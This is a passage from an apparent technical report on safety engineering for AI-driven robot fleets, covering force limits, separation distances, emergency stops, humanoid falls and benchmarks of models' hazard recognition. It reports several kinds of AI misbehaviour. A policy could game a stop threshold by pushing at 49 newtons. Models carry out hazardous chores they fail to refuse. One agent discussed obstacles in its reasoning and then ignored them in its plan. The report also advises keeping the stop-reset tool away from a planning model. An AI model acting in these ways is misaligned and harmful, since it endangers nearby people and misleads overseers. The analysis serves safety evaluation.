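Designers can raise the permitted speed by spreading the force over a larger area. Zanella and colleagues explain that the published force limits typically assume a contact area of no more than one square centimetre, and that doubling the area doubles the speed at which the pressure stays tolerable. This is why many arms built to work near people have rounded edges and soft coverings. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision tests in which the force stayed below 280 newtons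 at every speed from 0.2 to 0.7 metres per second, even with an industrial arm that failed to detect the collision. The result is encouraging for blunt contact but doesn't apply to contact with objects a gripper might be holding.

### Keeping the robot and the person apart

Speed and separation monitoring aims to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. The robot measures its distance from the nearest person and must brake once that distance falls to the protective separation distance, S_p. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula as

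S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

with these terms:

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. It equals v_h × (T_r + T_s), her speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, v_r × T_r.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or another body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
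- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the standard assumption when nothing measures her speed, while the robot approaches her at 1.0 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. Before the allowances C, Z_d and Z_r,

S_p = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 m

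The person's movement accounts for 0.64 metres of this distance, so better brakes help mainly by reducing how far she walks before the robot stops. If the sensor can misjudge her position by 10 cm, the distance rises to 0.99 metres.

Now suppose the robot relies on a slow vision-language model to notice people, and that the model needs 2 seconds. Nothing else changes:

S_p = 1.6 × (2 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 2 + 0.15 = 5.83 m

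Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres, and 5.8 metres is longer than many office rooms. The two-second delay is an assumption, and a faster model would need less distance. But the formula must use the longest possible delay rather than the average, so one slow answer from a busy server could make the distance too short.

The robot could keep moving at shorter distances if it slowed down as the person approached. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest permitted speed at any distance, assuming steady braking. The fast-reacting robot may move towards the person at up to 1.0 metre per second when she is 0.89 metres away and up to 0.52 metres per second when she is 0.5 metres away, but it must stand still at 0.16 metres. The slow-reacting robot must stand still whenever she is within 3.2 metres,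 because she could cover that distance before it responded.

A separate sensor that detects people quickly solves most of this problem. It only has to detect whether someone is there and how far away they are, so interpreting the scene can be left to the language model. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which the reaction time is 4 milliseconds, the arm moves at 5 metres per second, and S_p is only 0.236 metres before most allowances. The example seems optimistic because it assumes a braking distance of 0.05 metres. An arm that brakes steadily from 5 metres per second in the stated 0.1 seconds would need 0.25 metres, which would raise S_p to about 0.44 metres.

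Keeping people and robots apart can greatly reduce the time robots spend working. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people as they stacked blocks, solved puzzles and drove screws at a table, then simulated an arm sharing the space. When the arm stopped for anyone within 1.17 metres of its base, it completed only 6.8% of the movement it would have made without protection. Braking at the last safe moment raised this to 59.2%. Allowing contact at a constant 0.25 metres per second gave 38.5%, and software that matched the arm's energy to the kind of contact possible gave 92.6%. These tasks kept people unusually close to the arm, so a fleet in a quiet office would lose less time. Still, an operator who wants more data has a reason to prefer limits that permit contact.

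The two methods also combine well. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) notes that both cap the robot's speed. A controller can let the arm move quickly while the room is empty and apply the lower contact limit when someone comes close.

### The boundary of the permitted area

Each AutoRT robot was restricted to a bounding box whatever its task, so the box is well suited to hazards that stay in one place, such as a staircase.

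A box drawn around a whole kitchen, however, includes the stove and the coffee machine, so engineers would need to mark these as separate forbidden zones. They also have to decide which part of the robot the boundary applies to. If it applies only to the wheeled base, a robot at the edge with an 80 cm arm can reach 80 cm beyond it. To keep the gripper inside, engineers would have to move the base's boundary inwards by the length of the arm, plus the braking distance and any error in the robot's estimate of its own position.

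The boundary also restricts only the robot, so people can still enter the area where it works. A factory can put a fence along the boundary to keep them out, but a fence around an office kitchen would stop people from using the kitchen.

### What engineers have measured

Thumm and colleagues checked their energy limits on a real arm. They drove it into a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of body parts, taking five measurements for each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes. All 100 measurements stayed below the corresponding force limits. For the sharp shapes, the team calculated those limits from the energy values, because ISO has set no force limits for sharp contact.

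The test shows that the controller can keep a collision within a chosen limit when it has the right information. The researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test did not show that a camera would find a person in time. They also planned the arm's movements. Comparable measurements with a vision-language-action model choosing the movements are hard to find, although that case matters most for a fleet like AutoRT's.

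The forces in a collision depend on speed, mass and shape, not on which program chose the movement. If the controller enforces the cap whatever the policy outputs, much of the evidence should still apply. The main gaps are unusual postures, contact with untested parts of the arm, and unfamiliar objects in the gripper. An assessor could test all three by running the learned policy against padded sensors before anyone shares a room with the robot.

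Manufacturers make stronger claims. In the press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), Mantis Robotics calls the MR-1 the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with such certification. The company says sensors on the arm detect nearby objects, the arm adjusts its speed automatically, and all its safety features meet performance level d. SGS Fimko, an outside testing company, issued the certificate, but the claim to be first is Mantis's own.

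The arm has a top speed of 10 metres per second and a reach of 0.9 metres. At that speed it would travel 1 metre during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, so it must either react much faster or slow down well before a person comes within reach. The announcement gives no stopping time or separation distance, so a buyer cannot use it to check this. The certificate covers only Part 1 of ISO 10218, so a buyer who adds a gripper and lets a language model choose the objects still has to assess the complete system.

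### A knife, a cup of coffee, a falling jar and a child

If the 10 kg arm from the chest example picks up a kitchen knife and traps someone against a counter, the energy limit falls from 1.6 to 0.02 joules and the permitted speed from about 0.57 to 0.06 metres per second. A joint-force threshold does little to help, as with the scissors on the office table. Separation monitoring still works if the engineer adds the blade's length to the arm's reach, so a 20 cm blade increases the separation distance from 0.89 to 1.09 metres.

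To apply these stricter limits only when needed, the robot has to detect that it is holding a knife. It could instead treat every object as sharp, but it would then need ten seconds to move its gripper across a 60 cm table. That might be acceptable for a robot gathering data overnight, but less so for one that people are waiting for.

The separation formula does not account for spills, which quick stops make more likely when a robot carries a full cup of hot coffee. The robot in the separation example brakes from 1.0 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared, or about a third of gravity. This tilts the coffee's surface to a slope of about one in three. In a cup 8 cm wide, the coffee rises about 1.4 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can carry it higher. If it leaves the cup at 1.0 metre per second from a height of 90 cm, it lands about 43 cm further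 on.

A gentler, one-second stop would reduce the rise to about 4 mm. But it would increase the braking distance to half a metre and the separation distance to 2.36 metres, since the person would have longer to walk towards the robot. An engineer therefore can't set the braking rate for people and for coffee independently. A lid would avoid this trade-off, as would a lower speed for open cups, though the robot would again have to recognise an open cup. AutoRT's written rules named sharp and electrical objects but not hot liquids. In one of the worked examples in its prompt, the filter even sent a human operator a request to pour a kettle into a plant.

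The arm's speed has little effect on the danger from a falling object. If a two-kilogram jar slips from the gripper and falls 0.8 metres onto someone, it hits with 15.7 joules of energy, nearly ten times the limit for blunt contact with the chest. Pausing the arm does not stop the jar from falling. Hartmann and colleagues include keeping hold of a load in the requirements for grippers, separate from the limits on contact.

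Engineers can still limit this hazard without identifying the object, by limiting its weight and height together. The energy of a fall is m × g × h, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A 500-gram object stays below 1.6 joules if it falls no more than about 33 cm onto a person. A robot restricted to 500 grams could therefore work fairly freely at table height but shouldn't reach over someone's head. AutoRT's weight rule was an instruction to the model not to lift anything heavier than a book. It did not mention height, and a falling book can also hurt someone.

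The limits are less reliable for children because the Mainz pain data came only from adults. An arm working one metre above the floor would meet a standing adult below the chest, but might hit a five-year-old in the face. Even with the adult limits, that difference would lower the permitted speed for a 10 kg arm from 0.57 to 0.15 metres per second. If an engineer adjusted the formula only for a child's weight, using 15 kg instead of 40 kg for the chest, the permitted speed would rise from 0.63 to 0.72 metres per second. The robot could then hit a child faster than an adult, because the formula allows for a lighter body recoiling more easily. The engineer would also need to lower the force limit, but the adult data doesn't show by how much.

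Children also run, and if one approaches at 3 metres per second, the separation distance grows from 0.89 to 1.45 metres. A sensor mounted to detect adult torsos may miss the child. The 2025 standard excludes domestic settings, so an engineer designing for a home can't simply adopt its numbers. The engineer could restrict the robot to rooms with only adults present, but this wouldn't stop a child from entering, so the room would also need a closed door or an attentive adult.

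## Stopping a robot, and when a stopped robot is safe

Limits on force and distance protect people by stopping the robot, which helps only if the robot is harmless once it has stopped. A motionless arm can still hold a hot pan or press someone's hand against a counter, and a robot that balances on two legs may fall over.

### Three triggers and three categories

Engineers distinguish stops by what triggers them. A normal stop ends ordinary work, for example when the robot finishes a task. The robot triggers a protective stop itself when it detects that it has reached a limit, as in AutoRT's force pause. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a red button, and AutoRT's supervisors had a physical switch for this.

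IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories by what happens to the motors' power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | What holds the machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes or friction |
| 1 | Stays on while the controller slows the machine, then cut | Brakes or friction |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | The motors |

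Each category has its own risk, so a higher number doesn't mean a better stop. Category 0 depends on the fewest things working, and it stops the arm even if the controller has crashed. But nothing coordinates the joints any more, so the arm may leave its planned path while the brakes take hold. Category 1 keeps the arm on its path but relies on the controller a little longer. If the controller doesn't respond to the command and a timer cuts the power after half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 cm before the brakes engage.

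Category 2 lets the robot resume fastest, which suits a fleet whose robots stop whenever someone walks past. A separate safety function must usually check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves. Designers can't use category 2 for an emergency stop, because the person pressing the button may be reacting to a faulty controller, and category 2 would leave that controller in charge of powered motors.

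### Why the button supplements other safeguards

ISO treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which means designers may add it to guards, sensors and speed limits but may not use it to replace them. Someone has to notice the danger and press the button, and even an alert supervisor can't do that within the 28 milliseconds a collision takes to reach its peak force.

The stop button remains valuable for trouble that no sensor measures, such as smoke, a spreading spill or a policy that has started to behave oddly. An assessor should first make the risk acceptable without the button and then add it. Using the button to justify a faster arm would replace a speed limit that always applies with reliance on a person who may be looking elsewhere.

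### The assumption that no power means no danger

A safe state is one that a machine can reach and stay in at acceptable risk. For most industrial machines, designers choose the unpowered state. Many robot arms have brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so the arm stops and stays still whether someone presses the stop button, a cable breaks or the power fails. The designer doesn't have to predict which fault will occur, and the stop doesn't depend on a working computer.

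Cutting the power stops the motors from supplying energy, but it does nothing about gravity, heat from a stove or the force stored in a squeezed hand. Designers of a factory cell can check for these hazards once, but a robot with an open-ended list of tasks can stop halfway through something that nobody considered.

Suppose a robot arm is holding a frying pan of oil over a lit burner when someone walks up and triggers a protective stop. The brakes lock the arm, but the oil keeps heating. If one kilowatt of heat reaches half a kilogram of oil, the oil warms by about one degree Celsius per second. At that rate, oil at a frying temperature of 180 °C takes about three minutes to reach 360 °C, roughly the temperature at which cooking oil can ignite by itself. If the gripper opens when it loses power, the pan falls well before then.

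The robot could move the pan aside before stopping, but that movement might burn the person whose approach caused the stop. It is better to wire the burner to the same stop signal as the arm and to use a gripper that keeps its hold without power. Both measures require an engineer to plan for a robot working at a stove. If no one has done so, the stove should be a forbidden zone.

Brakes can also keep a person trapped. In the earlier collision model, an arm pressing on someone's chest with 140 newtons compresses the tissue by

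140 N ÷ 25 N/mm = 5.6 mm

Moving the robot back about a centimetre, or slightly more if the arm has flexed, would therefore remove the force. After a category 2 stop, the robot could do this under its own power, retracing its path to avoid dragging a held tool across the person. After a category 0 or 1 stop, a bystander needs a way to release the brakes by hand. Someone also has to support the arm, since it may sag onto the trapped person when the brakes open. The complementary measures in ISO 12100 include the emergency stop and measures for freeing trapped people.

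A robot stopped in a doorway becomes dangerous when people have to leave in a hurry. A base 60 cm wide in a 90 cm doorway leaves a gap of only 30 cm, and locked wheels make the robot hard to push aside. A fire alarm should send each robot to a clear spot before it stops, provided its path is free, because stopping the whole fleet immediately would leave the robots wherever they happened to be. Staff also need a way to unlock the wheels of a robot with a flat battery. Where possible, the area where robots are permitted should exclude escape routes.

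These remedies differ too much for one stopping routine to cover them. An operator could narrow the problem by allowing only tasks that the robot can safely abandon at any moment, which would include wiping a table but not holding a pan over a flame. The task filter could predict what would happen if the robot froze halfway through each proposed task, but these predictions would be no more reliable than the filter's other judgements.

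### Robots that fall when the power goes

A walking humanoid contradicts the assumption most directly, because it needs power to stay upright. Treat one as a uniform rod 1.7 metres tall with a mass of 60 kg. As it topples, its centre of mass drops 0.85 metres and releases

60 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 500 joules

This energy is more than 300 times the 1.6-joule limit for blunt contact with the chest, though a person who was hit would absorb only part of it. From a lean of five degrees, the rod takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, and its top end hits at 7 metres per second. The rod is a pessimistic model, because a robot whose knees and hips go limp would crumple and reach less far.

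The robot could kneel or sit down first and then cut its power, which is a category 1 stop with a long first phase. If kneeling takes two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres before it finishes, so the robot has to react to people much farther away. It also needs a clear patch of floor.

Kneeling requires working sensors, leg motors and a battery, whereas cutting the power does not. Suppose each of twelve leg joints fails dangerously 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the upper end of performance level d, and any one failure makes the robot fall. The combined rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only level a. Twenty such robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would together have about one fall every two years from this cause. Backup motors or a controller that can balance with one weak joint would lower the rate. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*,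 a review of 121 studies, Sárosi (2025) found that recent research on physical safety emphasises such fault-tolerant control for hardware failures and falls.

When balance control fails, the robot can't lower itself gently. The only protections left are those engineers set up beforehand, such as an overhead frame that catches the robot or a barrier that keeps people too far away for it to hit them when it falls. For a fleet that mainly needs arms, a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the problem.

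### A standard still in draft

Existing standards do not fully cover balancing mobile robots in industrial settings. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot's mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Carole Franklin directs standards development at A3, a US automation trade association, and belongs to the ISO committee responsible for the standard. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that she told an industry conference the field struggles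 to agree on what a humanoid is, because the numbers of arms, legs and wheels vary so much. Classifying robots by whether they could fall without power avoids that disagreement and addresses the risk in stopping them.

According to Franklin, ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028. She called this three-year schedule fast for a standard. ISO (2025) listed the text as a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it was a committee draft under review by national standards bodies. DIN, the German standards institute, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the result as a German and European standard.

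Even when finished, the standard will leave it unclear whether much of a fleet like AutoRT's is covered. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which might include an office with locked entrances but not a home. The draft also excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely, so a humanoid steered by remote control could fall outside the standard, even though the same machine would be covered when running a learned policy. AutoRT switched between human and automatic control from one episode to the next, and a humanoid fleet that does the same should apply the stricter requirements throughout. Part 1 covers only the robot, and ISO plans to develop a second part on integrating it into an application.

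Companies may not wait for ISO's Part 1. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, which means by April 2028, a month before ISO's target for Part 1.

### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian humanoid robot company, includes a dispute over emergency stops. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

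Gruendel claims that when he arrived in 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, risk assessments or system for reporting incidents. He says that in July 2025 he measured impacts from a Figure 02 robot at twenty times the threshold of pain, and calculated that they were more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

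The complaint says Gruendel then tried to have an emergency stop button added to protect employees working near the robots. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, it alleges that the company cooperated at first, then more or less abandoned the effort. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the filing, adds that Figure allegedly dropped certification of the emergency stop and let staff stand close to robots without reliable stop controls. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, says Gruendel had advised management in writing to keep a certified system.

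Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025 and, he says, cited a change in business direction. A company spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had "terminated" him "for poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants a jury trial. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations by early October 2026.

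The press accounts all draw on one side's complaint, so they are weak evidence about how Figure's robots behaved. The allegations still show the difference between having a stop button and having it certified. An uncertified button may work in every test, but nobody has independently checked how often it will fail. Even a certified button would not have prevented the alleged punch, which was over before anyone could have reacted. And if the button simply cut power to a walking robot, the robot would have fallen beside the employee.

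### Who may clear a stop

Releasing an emergency stop button should allow a restart but never start the machine. Someone should have to check the area and then give a separate start command. Otherwise, a person who frees a colleague's hand and resets the button could start the robot arm while the hand is still beside it.

The operator can make the permission needed to restart a robot depend on what caused the stop. Requiring a person to approve the restart after every protective stop would make a fleet in a busy office nearly useless.

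| Cause of the stop | Who clears it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone came too close | The safety controller | Sensors cover the whole area and detect nobody |
| Force on the joints passed its threshold | A person beside the robot | Nobody is trapped and the load is secure |
| Someone pressed the emergency button | A trained person at the robot | The reason for pressing it has gone |

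Letting a robot resume automatically after it stops for a person who came too close is reasonable only if its sensors can detect anyone still nearby, including someone kneeling behind a counter. A remote supervisor has a similar problem when deciding whether to clear a stop triggered by contact force, because the robot's camera may not show what its elbow is pressing against.

Developers should keep any reset command off the list of tools available to the language model that plans the task, so that the model cannot clear a stop. Otherwise, a model that had failed to detect a trapped hand could clear the stop and let the robot continue while the hand was still trapped.

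### Why a stop is not a failed attempt

Learning software has to record a stopped episode somehow, and counting it as an ordinary failure can send robots back towards the danger. Imagine applying Fang and colleagues' practice rule, which weights each task by its recent failure rate, to the same task in an empty room and in a busy kitchen. Left alone, the robot would succeed 90% of the time in either place, but people walking past stop 40% of its attempts in the kitchen. Its recorded success there is

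0.9 × 0.6 = 54%

The kitchen version then has a weight of 0.46 and the other 0.1, so the robot does 82% of its practice in the kitchen, where people keep getting in its way, although it has nothing more to learn there. An automatic retry after a force stop could be worse, because the robot might push on the same person again.

Penalising the policy for each stop creates a different problem. If the arm pauses at 50 newtons and only the pause reduces its reward, the policy can learn to push at 49. Deleting stopped episodes avoids both problems but removes the record of what went wrong.

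Storing a stop as a separate outcome, with its cause, is safer than counting it in the success rate. When the cause was force or a pressed button, the software should also suspend that task in that scene until a person has reviewed the recording. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that robots need to learn from every unexpected situation and failure. A reviewed stop can still serve that purpose. An engineer might find that the robot gripped a cup badly and would benefit from more practice, or that a child had run under the arm and the robot should not have been working there.

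## Whether models recognise physical danger

Force and distance sensors can't distinguish a kitchen knife from a spatula, so a fleet that applies stricter limits to blades and open cups of coffee needs a model that recognises these objects. The model also has to identify tasks that are too dangerous to start.

### Four abilities in one kitchen

Semantic safety depends on at least four abilities: seeing a hazard, foreseeing the injury it could cause, respecting the limits of the robot's body, and acting or asking for help in time. A model can have one of these abilities without having the others.

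Suppose someone asks a robot to clear an office kitchen counter where a kettle has just boiled and a colleague sits reading at the far end. The model planning the robot's actions may fail to detect the steam and treat the kettle like any other object. It may detect that the kettle is hot but still plan a path over the colleague's lap because it doesn't predict a scald. A model that predicts the scald might choose a safer path but have the robot lift the two-kilogram kettle with a gripper that can hold only one kilogram. A model that avoids all these errors might still decide too late that the robot should ask for help, three seconds after the arm has started lifting.

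*AGENTSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for robot-controlling models, scores perception, planning and execution separately, because a single safety score would not show which ability was missing and each failure needs a different remedy. For example, a better camera might reveal steam from a kettle but not the kettle's weight. The benchmark counts a completed task as a success if the instruction was harmless and as a safety failure if it was hazardous.

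### From hospital records to test questions

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that covers all four abilities to some degree. It succeeds the benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025). The team started from 2023 records in a national database, to which about 100 US hospitals contribute roughly 500,000 short descriptions of emergency-room injuries a year. One record describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

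Gemini 2.5 Pro turned these records into short scenes and proposed an action for each, such as alerting the grandmother. A second model could criticise the drafts and send them back for revision. Google's image and video generators produced the pictures and clips for other parts of the benchmark. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the team dropped items on which the raters disagreed too much.

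The finished benchmark has 319 written scenes, 287 videos of five to ten seconds, and 164 images, each paired with a rule about the robot's body. In September 2025, Jindal and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller models from the same three families. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are a baseline for newer ones.

| Question | Material | Result |
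|---|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | Text | 92.3% correct, average of the three large models |
| Is the risk highly severe? | Text | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| What would this action do to the risk? | Text | 74% correct for the top models |
| How severe would an injury be after the action? | Text | 66% correct for the top models |
| Which objects may this robot handle? | Image | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |
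| When is the last moment to intervene? | Video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The 92.3% figure measures how well models foresee an injury once somebody has pointed out the hazard. When a sentence mentions the pill, the model doesn't have to pick it out from everything else in the room. When the models had to recognise risks in video, accuracy was lower by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped less, but it may have had an advantage because it helped to write the scenes and another Google model rendered them.

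The 74% score for predicting an action's effect is a poor guide to how often a model would approve a harmful action. Models chose whether each action eliminates the risk, reduces it, increases it or leaves it unchanged. Only 41 of the 319 actions increase the risk, and these are the ones a robot most needs to reject. A model that misjudged all 41 and got everything else right would still score 87%.

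The written scenes hardly test for false alarms either, because only six of them carry no risk of injury. The videos test for them better, because 94 show realistic injuries and 193 only look worrying. But a model that always answered "no risk" would be correct on 67% of the videos.

In the timing test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres. The half-second window also allows answers that come slightly after the last useful moment, when a robot could no longer prevent the injury. The models were answering questions about recorded clips, whereas a robot has to decide while the accident is developing.

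The time a model takes to answer adds to the delay. When the AI developer Anthropic tested models that chose a simulated robot's forces directly, it paused the simulator between calls to the model. Without the pauses, many tests would have failed simply because the models reacted too slowly.

### Rules about the robot's own body

In the image test, a model receives a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and a request to point to the objects it can handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. The model with the lowest violation rate in the main comparison would have sent the robot to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% of images. A model that pointed at nothing would have no violations, so a low violation rate doesn't show that a model is useful.

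Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 seem to have broken rules about grippers about as often as other rules, which points to a more general weakness. Gripper rules accounted for 26.1% of violations by Claude Opus 4.1 and 20% of those by GPT-5, and they made up 37 of the 164 test items, or about 23%. Jindal and colleagues instead conclude that models may have learned too little about robot hardware, because gripper rules caused the most errors.

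In one example, a model recognised a hazard but still chose it. The rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the image showed a climbing rope with a smoking, glowing section. When asked to point to items that met the rule, an earlier Gemini reasoning model correctly identified the glowing section as the part to avoid. It then misread the request as asking for items that broke the rule and pointed to that section, which a robot following the answer would have reached for.

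The team then trained this model on 200 further examples. Each example listed all the objects in an image, marked each as permitted or forbidden, and pointed only to the permitted ones. A second stage of training penalised the model for pointing to anything forbidden. After both stages, the model had the lowest violation rate of any in the study, and its written reasoning was about half as long as before. On the rope image, it avoided the glowing section, but its list marked rope coiled on the ground as forbidden in one entry and permitted in another.

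This is a large effect from 200 examples, but the training and test images came from the same generation process, so the improvement may not carry over to photographs of real kitchens. The training may also have slightly reduced the model's general pointing ability. On a separate test of that ability, all four subscores fell by between 1.6 and 2.9 points, though the team found the change in the average statistically insignificant.

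Letting models reason longer before answering also reduced violations, especially for small models. The added delay is safe before a robot starts a task, but not while it is moving near people. The small models that could run quickly on the robot itself were generally less accurate. GPT-5-mini, for instance, scored 20% below GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. It therefore makes sense to have a large model examine the scene before the arm moves, and to leave fast reactions to dedicated sensors.

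### A planner that can refuse

Google DeepMind's next benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, was released in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2 and its reasoning model, ER 2. It tests decisions made while a robot works. Parada says it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human intervention when it is uncertain. In the kitchen, a model with these abilities would recognise that the gripper is too weak to lift the kettle, withhold the command, and have the robot ask the colleague to move it.

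Google's announcements describe what ASIMOV-Agentic tests for but leave ER 2's results to a separate safety technical report. On other safety tests, Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They add that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

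Because stopping for people is a safety function as ISO defines the term, an engineer relying on it needs to know its longest reaction time and its rate of dangerous failures, which a successful demonstration doesn't establish.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about the previous generation, Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes a similar feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card for ER 2 claims significant gains in monitoring human safety, but rules out safety-critical work and asks users to exercise discretion before any production, commercial or public use. An operator can reasonably use ER 2's halts in addition to a safety-rated person sensor, but shouldn't remove the sensor because ER 2 did well in a test.

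*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because the benchmark checks a model under test conditions without certifying the complete system or determining what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a model that usually handles kettles safely could still be unsuitable for a laboratory where the kettle holds solvent.

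Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026, with a method for checking the robot's reasoning as it acts. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that, by Google's figures, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. No outside body has verified these figures, and they are hard to use without the starting rates. If they are relative increases, a 43% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%.

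### Dangerous chores

In 2024, outside researchers used a benchmark called SafeAgentBench to test whether nine robot-planning programs would refuse hazardous household tasks in a simulated home. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the most cautious program rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks when it used GPT-4. Another, ProgPrompt, rejected 7% and caused the hazardous outcome in 51%.

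In the remaining 42% of tasks, ProgPrompt neither refused nor produced the hazardous outcome. Failing at the task therefore prevented six times as many hazardous outcomes as refusing it did. This protection shrinks as models become more capable. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at completing ordinary robot tasks.

The same paper tested six models from 2026, including Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four unsafe instructions for a two-armed robot. The tasks were labelled *doll*, *burner*, *toaster* and *brick*. Most refusals were for one task, apparently *doll*. No model refused any of the other three more than 5% of the time, even though those tasks could endanger people in the room, for example by starting a fire.

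One possible explanation is that developers train chatbots to refuse requests that sound violent. An instruction to attack a doll sounds violent, whereas an instruction to put something on a burner sounds like a chore. If so, these models are better at detecting bad intentions than hazards. This would be a serious weakness in a fleet that proposes its own tasks, because its dangerous proposals would usually sound like chores.

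Results on physical robots are still sparse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a real arm, produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks, with one trial each. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 55%, even if the tasks are a fair sample. That would still be far too high for a robot protected only by the model's refusals.

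### From a score to a safe robot

An operator who offers a benchmark score as evidence that a robot is safe assumes that the test scenes resemble the places where the robot works, that recognising a danger leads to a safe action, that small changes to the input don't change the model's answers, and that the remaining errors are rare enough to accept.

ASIMOV-2.0 is realistic in that it draws on actual injuries, including rare ones that researchers might not think of. But these injuries come from accidents in ordinary life, and a robot can cause other kinds, for example by stopping while it holds a pan over a flame. The team also rebalanced the records across types of injury, so a score isn't an average over the scenes a robot would meet. Dropping the items on which raters disagreed made the answers more reliable, but it probably removed some of the hardest cases, such as a mug that may or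 may not be full.

Tests in simulation can also miss problems. *LEASH* (2026) reports that AI-controlled robots struggled to balance their task with collaboration when real people were present, although they proceeded smoothly in similar simulated scenes. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) proposes a benchmark to look for such differences. It applies the same safety criteria first to written commands with invented sensor readings, then to simulated sensors, and finally to a real humanoid. If a model passes on text but fails on the humanoid, engineers can see at which stage its behaviour changed.

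The weakest assumption seems to be that a model that recognises danger will also act safely. A robot asked to clear a counter gets no hint that danger is involved, unlike a model answering a benchmark question about the most likely injury. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes AI agents that reliably approved valid actions when they were given all the evidence, but succeeded far less often on the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. It also cites an agent that discussed obstacles in its written reasoning, then ignored them in its plans. Operators should therefore test what the robot does rather than accept sensible reasoning in a log as proof of safe behaviour.

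Small changes can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports on tests by Robocurve in which robots behaved dangerously in 27% of trials. The figure rose to 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. In one trial, a robot facing a baguette and a baby doll was told to stab the object that wasn't the bread. The article is a second-hand account and doesn't give the number of trials, but blur is a realistic problem for a mobile robot, as it was for AutoRT.

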